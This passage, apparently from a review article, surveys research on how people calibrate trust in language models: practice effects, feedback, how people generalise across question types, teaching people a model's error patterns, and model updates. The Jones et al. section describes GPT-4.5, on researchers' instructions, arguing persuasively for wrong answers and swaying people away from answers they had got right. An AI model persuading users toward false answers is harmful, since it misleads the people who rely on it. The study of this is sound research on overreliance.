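| Ask a separate true-false question about each option | No | Yes |
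| Trust facts, doubt long reasoning and arithmetic | No | Yes |

The QuALITY participants asked for quotations and looked them up, as the researchers had suggested. They may have learned that this was the best suggestion, since one of them called it the most reliable strategy. The researchers also recommended several resets per conversation, but participants hardly ever reset.

The last two habits in the table, both from MMLU, are the most likely to be ones that participants worked out for themselves. They may still have learned them from the instructions or training. Bowman and colleagues gave the MMLU group "a slight variant" of the instructions but did not print it, and the paper does not describe the training that Surge AI gave participants.

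### A hundred questions and almost no improvement

Participants' scores rose by an average of only 0.7 points from the first half of their assisted work to the second, so there is little sign that they were learning which answers to believe. Two of the four MMLU participants and three of the four QuALITY participants improved.

Eight people are too few to show that nobody learned anything. Each half had 50 questions, so for someone who scores about 76%, the difference between the two halves has a standard error of 8 or 9 points. Averaging over eight people reduces it to about 3. The result is compatible with a true improvement of 5 points or a small decline.

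Comparing halves also misses fast learning. Suppose a participant gets 60% of the first ten questions right and 77% from then on. The two halves would differ by only 3.4 points, although the participant improved by 17. Others may have learned to reach the same answers with fewer messages, which would not affect accuracy.

Practice cannot explain why participants did better with the model than without it. They answered all the assisted questions before the unaided ones, so any general benefit from practice would have raised the unaided scores.

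### Learning with and without the right answers

Seeing the right answers may still matter a great deal. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, compared people who saw them with people who did not. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since withdrawn. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time with some people and for the wrong answer every time with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

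The table gives the percentage of people whose answer matched the model's at the end of the fifth conversation. The first two rows come from separate experiments. The last two come from a larger experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 420 psychology students to see the right answers or not.

| Experiment | Saw the right answers | Model had always been right | Model had always been wrong |
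|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 95 | 61 |
| Second | No | 90 | 89 |
| Third | Yes | 67 | 21 |
| Third | No | 38 | 48 |

People who saw the right answers relied much more on the model with the good record. People who did not see them relied on both models about equally (the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance).

The percentages are lower in the third experiment because the fifth question was chosen differently. In the first two experiments, it was one the participant had been very unsure about, and the researchers estimated that about 40% of people in the first experiment would have switched by chance. In the third, it was the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the model argued for the wrong answer. Two thirds of the people who had seen the model be right four times gave up their correct answer. They had learned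 from feedback that the model was reliable, which made them more likely to follow it when it was wrong.

People without feedback resisted some of the model's wrong claims but did not conclude that it was a bad adviser. In the second experiment, participants felt sure about the first four questions. When the model disagreed with them on those, it persuaded them 83% of the time if it was arguing for right answers and 53% if it was arguing for wrong ones. Afterwards, they also rated the always-wrong model as somewhat more often incorrect. But when they reached a question they were unsure about, they followed it 89% of the time.

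A further experiment, with GPT-5 and human advisers, suggests that people start out trusting a model, gain little trust when its answers are right, and lose much of it when some are wrong. The researchers had expected people to start out wary and grow more trusting. Participants didn't know whether their adviser was a person or a model. In first conversations where the adviser disagreed with the participant, the model persuaded 83% of people and the human advisers persuaded 50%. The model persuaded 90% after giving four right answers, which was not a significant increase, and 55% after giving two right and two wrong.

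Jones's models are an extreme case, because they argued as persuasively as they could for whatever answer the researchers had chosen. They were also easy to judge if the right answers were on screen. A model that is right 90% of the time has a 66% chance of getting four answers in a row right, compared with 32% for a model that is right 75% of the time, so someone comparing two ordinary models would need many more questions. The 2022 participants had enough questions to judge their model's overall accuracy, but that was of limited use because they needed to know which of its answers to doubt.

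### Judging one ability by another

To predict whether a model will answer a new question correctly, people have to generalise from the questions it has already answered. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people do this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including all 57 MMLU subjects.

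For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. For example, seeing a model answer a question about a television comedy did not change how well they expected it to do arithmetic. The exceptions were fairly predictable. A small language model trained on the judgments could tell a pair that changed people's minds from one that didn't 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It predicted a change of mind in 46% of cases after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. The difficulty of the question also mattered. A right answer to a simple question about colours barely raised people's confidence in a model's chemistry, but a wrong one lowered it.

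In one published example of such reasoning leading people to the wrong conclusion, Llama 2 correctly answered an economics question about how people divide extra income between spending and saving. People who saw this became more confident that it would also correctly calculate ((−8 × 1 × −1 + −5) + (−2 − −3 + 1 × −7)). The answer is −3, but the model got it wrong.

The inference would usually have been sound for a person, because people learn to add and subtract years before they study economics. Suppose a user is 60% sure that the model will get the sum right, and thinks the economics answer is twice as likely to come from someone who can do such sums as from someone who can't. The user's confidence then rises to 75%. If the two abilities are unrelated in the model, it should have stayed at 60%. The 2022 participant who noticed that the model could do calculus despite its poor arithmetic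 avoided this mistake, probably because they had seen the sums marked wrong. The equivalent mistake today would be to trust a model on an obscure date because it is good at mathematics.

People can get more wrong answers from a better model if they generalise wrongly from what they have seen it do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. The second is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it do advanced calculus will reasonably give it all three kinds of problem, and if they are equally common, a third of the answers will be wrong. The first model's user gives it only arithmetic and gets no wrong answers.

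The researchers looked for this effect in eight real models by scoring how well people's expectations, as predicted by the small model, matched each model's answers. When trusting a wrong answer counted no more than doubting a right one, GPT-4 ranked first with 0.569 and Alpaca, which is much smaller than GPT-4, ranked last with 0.466. When trusting a wrong answer counted 99 times as much, as it might in medicine, Alpaca ranked first with 0.392 and GPT-4 last with 0.379. The gap is tiny and rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions, so it is weak evidence that GPT-4 was more misleading than Alpaca. It does suggest that GPT-4's greater ability had not made its mistakes easier to foresee. People would have given both models' wrong answers a little over a 60% chance of being right.

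Errors on easy tasks may damage trust less than these judgments imply. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 Americans watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. They bid 27 cents on average after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

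The small effect of the number of failures is more surprising. If the tool's success rate had carried over exactly, a turn with it would have been worth 45 cents after one failure in ten and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents. The bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants had to write their own requests to the tool, so those who saw one failure may have bid low because they were also allowing for their own mistakes. Even so, those who saw five failures bid nearly as much.

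### After an early mistake

The researchers pointed out the failures to these participants. In ordinary use, an error changes a person's trust only if the person notices it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), an experiment with flawed chains of reasoning, reports that people who spotted the flaw trusted the model much less, while those who missed it trusted the model about as much as when the reasoning had no errors.

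People who lose trust in a model after it makes mistakes may not regain it quickly. In *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Rejc (2026) had 18 people operate a juice-mixing machine while wearing a headset that displayed an accurate manual and a chat assistant. The assistant got three of the 16 steps wrong in plausible ways in the first of three tasks, and made no mistakes in the other two. Average trust fell from 3.08 to 2.63 on a five-point scale after the first task and stayed at about that level.

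Eleven people followed at least one of the wrong steps, and their trust fell only from 3.14 to 2.92. Among the seven who followed none, trust fell from 2.98 to 2.17 and was still 2.17 at the end of the session, after two tasks in which the assistant made no mistakes. With so few people, the difference between the groups could be due to chance, but it fits the experiment on flawed reasoning. The people who judged the first task most accurately may therefore have ended up underrating the assistant.

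Such distrust can sustain itself, because someone who stops asking a model a certain kind of question after a bad answer will never see it get one right. But many people do not react to errors this way. When Ryser and colleagues asked users of language models how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% said it was unchanged, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Some of those who reported a significant loss had apparently not known about hallucinations until they saw the example in the survey.

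### Practice and the value of help

Practice changes people's ability as well as their view of the model, which can change what kind of help is useful. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who had compared nine kinds of help from an AI fact-checker, went back to the same pool of people after they had done more fact-checking. The team found that people working without help now judged 82.7% of sentences correctly, up from 75.1%.

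On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was lowest, quotations had earlier raised people's accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%. Later, people got 74.1% right on their own, and quotations made no significant difference. People may have become better at finding the same evidence themselves.

The fullest form of help now reduced accuracy. People who saw the quotations with the fact-checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence score got 70.0% right, while people working alone got 74.1% right, a significant difference. The same material without the confidence score made no significant difference.

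Copying an inaccurate fact-checker lowers people's scores more if they judge well on their own. The fact-checker was right on only 60.5% of these sentences. If people who would score 74.1% alone copied its verdict on three sentences in ten, regardless of whether it was right, their score would drop by four percentage points, to 70.0%. People who would score 67.3% alone would lose only two points by doing the same, and the quotations could easily make up for that loss.

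Learning may not explain all of the improvement. The researchers did not assign who would practise and who would not, and weaker fact-checkers may have dropped out between rounds. Some people had also practised on other teams' fact-checking tasks. Still, advice about which aid works best for a newcomer evidently may not hold for the same person months later.

### Teaching people where a model fails

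People could be taught a model's weak points instead of having to discover them. In 2023, Mozannar and others used a program to find groups of MMLU questions that GPT-3.5-turbo often got wrong, and taught people to rely on their own judgment for those. The lessons did not make people more accurate when they worked with the model. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) examines why this attempt failed.

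Stringham and colleagues first checked whether the model had any weak points worth teaching people about, using two measures. The coverage of a group of questions is the share of all the model's errors that fall in that group, and its error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. If a model makes 100 errors in all, and gets 30 percentage questions wrong and 60 right, then percentage questions have a coverage of 30% and an error ratio of 0.5. A rule about a group with low coverage isn't worth remembering, and a rule about a group with a low error ratio makes people reject too many good answers. The researchers required an error ratio of at least 0.5, or one wrong answer in three.

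Some groups did meet this standard, so a lack of material to teach does not explain why the 2023 lessons failed. But the program used in 2023 was poor at finding these groups, and other automatic methods had mixed results.

Measuring success by the combined accuracy of people and model was also part of the problem, because a person can learn that a model is bad at a certain kind of problem and still be unable to solve it without the model. Stringham and colleagues therefore also asked people to predict whether the model would get a question right. Teaching improved these predictions but not the combined accuracy. Better predictions can help someone decide when to consult a colleague or a textbook. The 2022 participants had no such alternative, so knowing that the model was bad at arithmetic helped them only if they could do the arithmetic themselves.

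### When the model changes

What people learn about one model's weaknesses may not apply to the next model. On a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found five types of problem on which GPT-3.5-turbo was wrong often enough to meet their standard. Together, these types accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had only one such type, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. If someone had memorised the five types and then switched to GPT-4o, at least four would no longer have met the standard, and even knowing the right one would not have helped them anticipate most of GPT-4o's errors. As a model improves, its remaining errors may become harder to summarise in rules that a person can remember.

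Users find out that a rule is out of date only if they see cases that contradict it. A person who learned in 2022 to do all arithmetic on a calculator would have had no chance to notice that models had become good at it. That habit wastes a little time. A new version that is worse at something the user has learned to trust is more dangerous, because the user has stopped checking.

Jones and colleagues point out that clear and prompt feedback is rare outside experiments. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear, and a rejected job application can have many causes besides a badly written letter. Suppose a model's error rate on one kind of question rises from 5% to 15% after an update. A user asks a hundred such questions and eventually learns the right answer to ten of them. The chance that the user will see at most one error among those ten is 54%. Seeing so few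 errors would have been normal before the update, so the user would have no reason to suspect that the error rate had tripled.

The developer knows when a model has changed, even if users cannot tell. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* recommends that developers tell users about modifications so that users know when to adjust their expectations. Users can also keep a list of questions whose answers they have already confirmed and try them on each new version. Twenty questions are enough to show that a model has gone from getting half of them right to nearly all, but too few to detect the update in the example, which would raise the expected number of errors among them from one to three. The questions should resemble those the user usually asks, because a model that answers economics questions well may still get arithmetic wrong.
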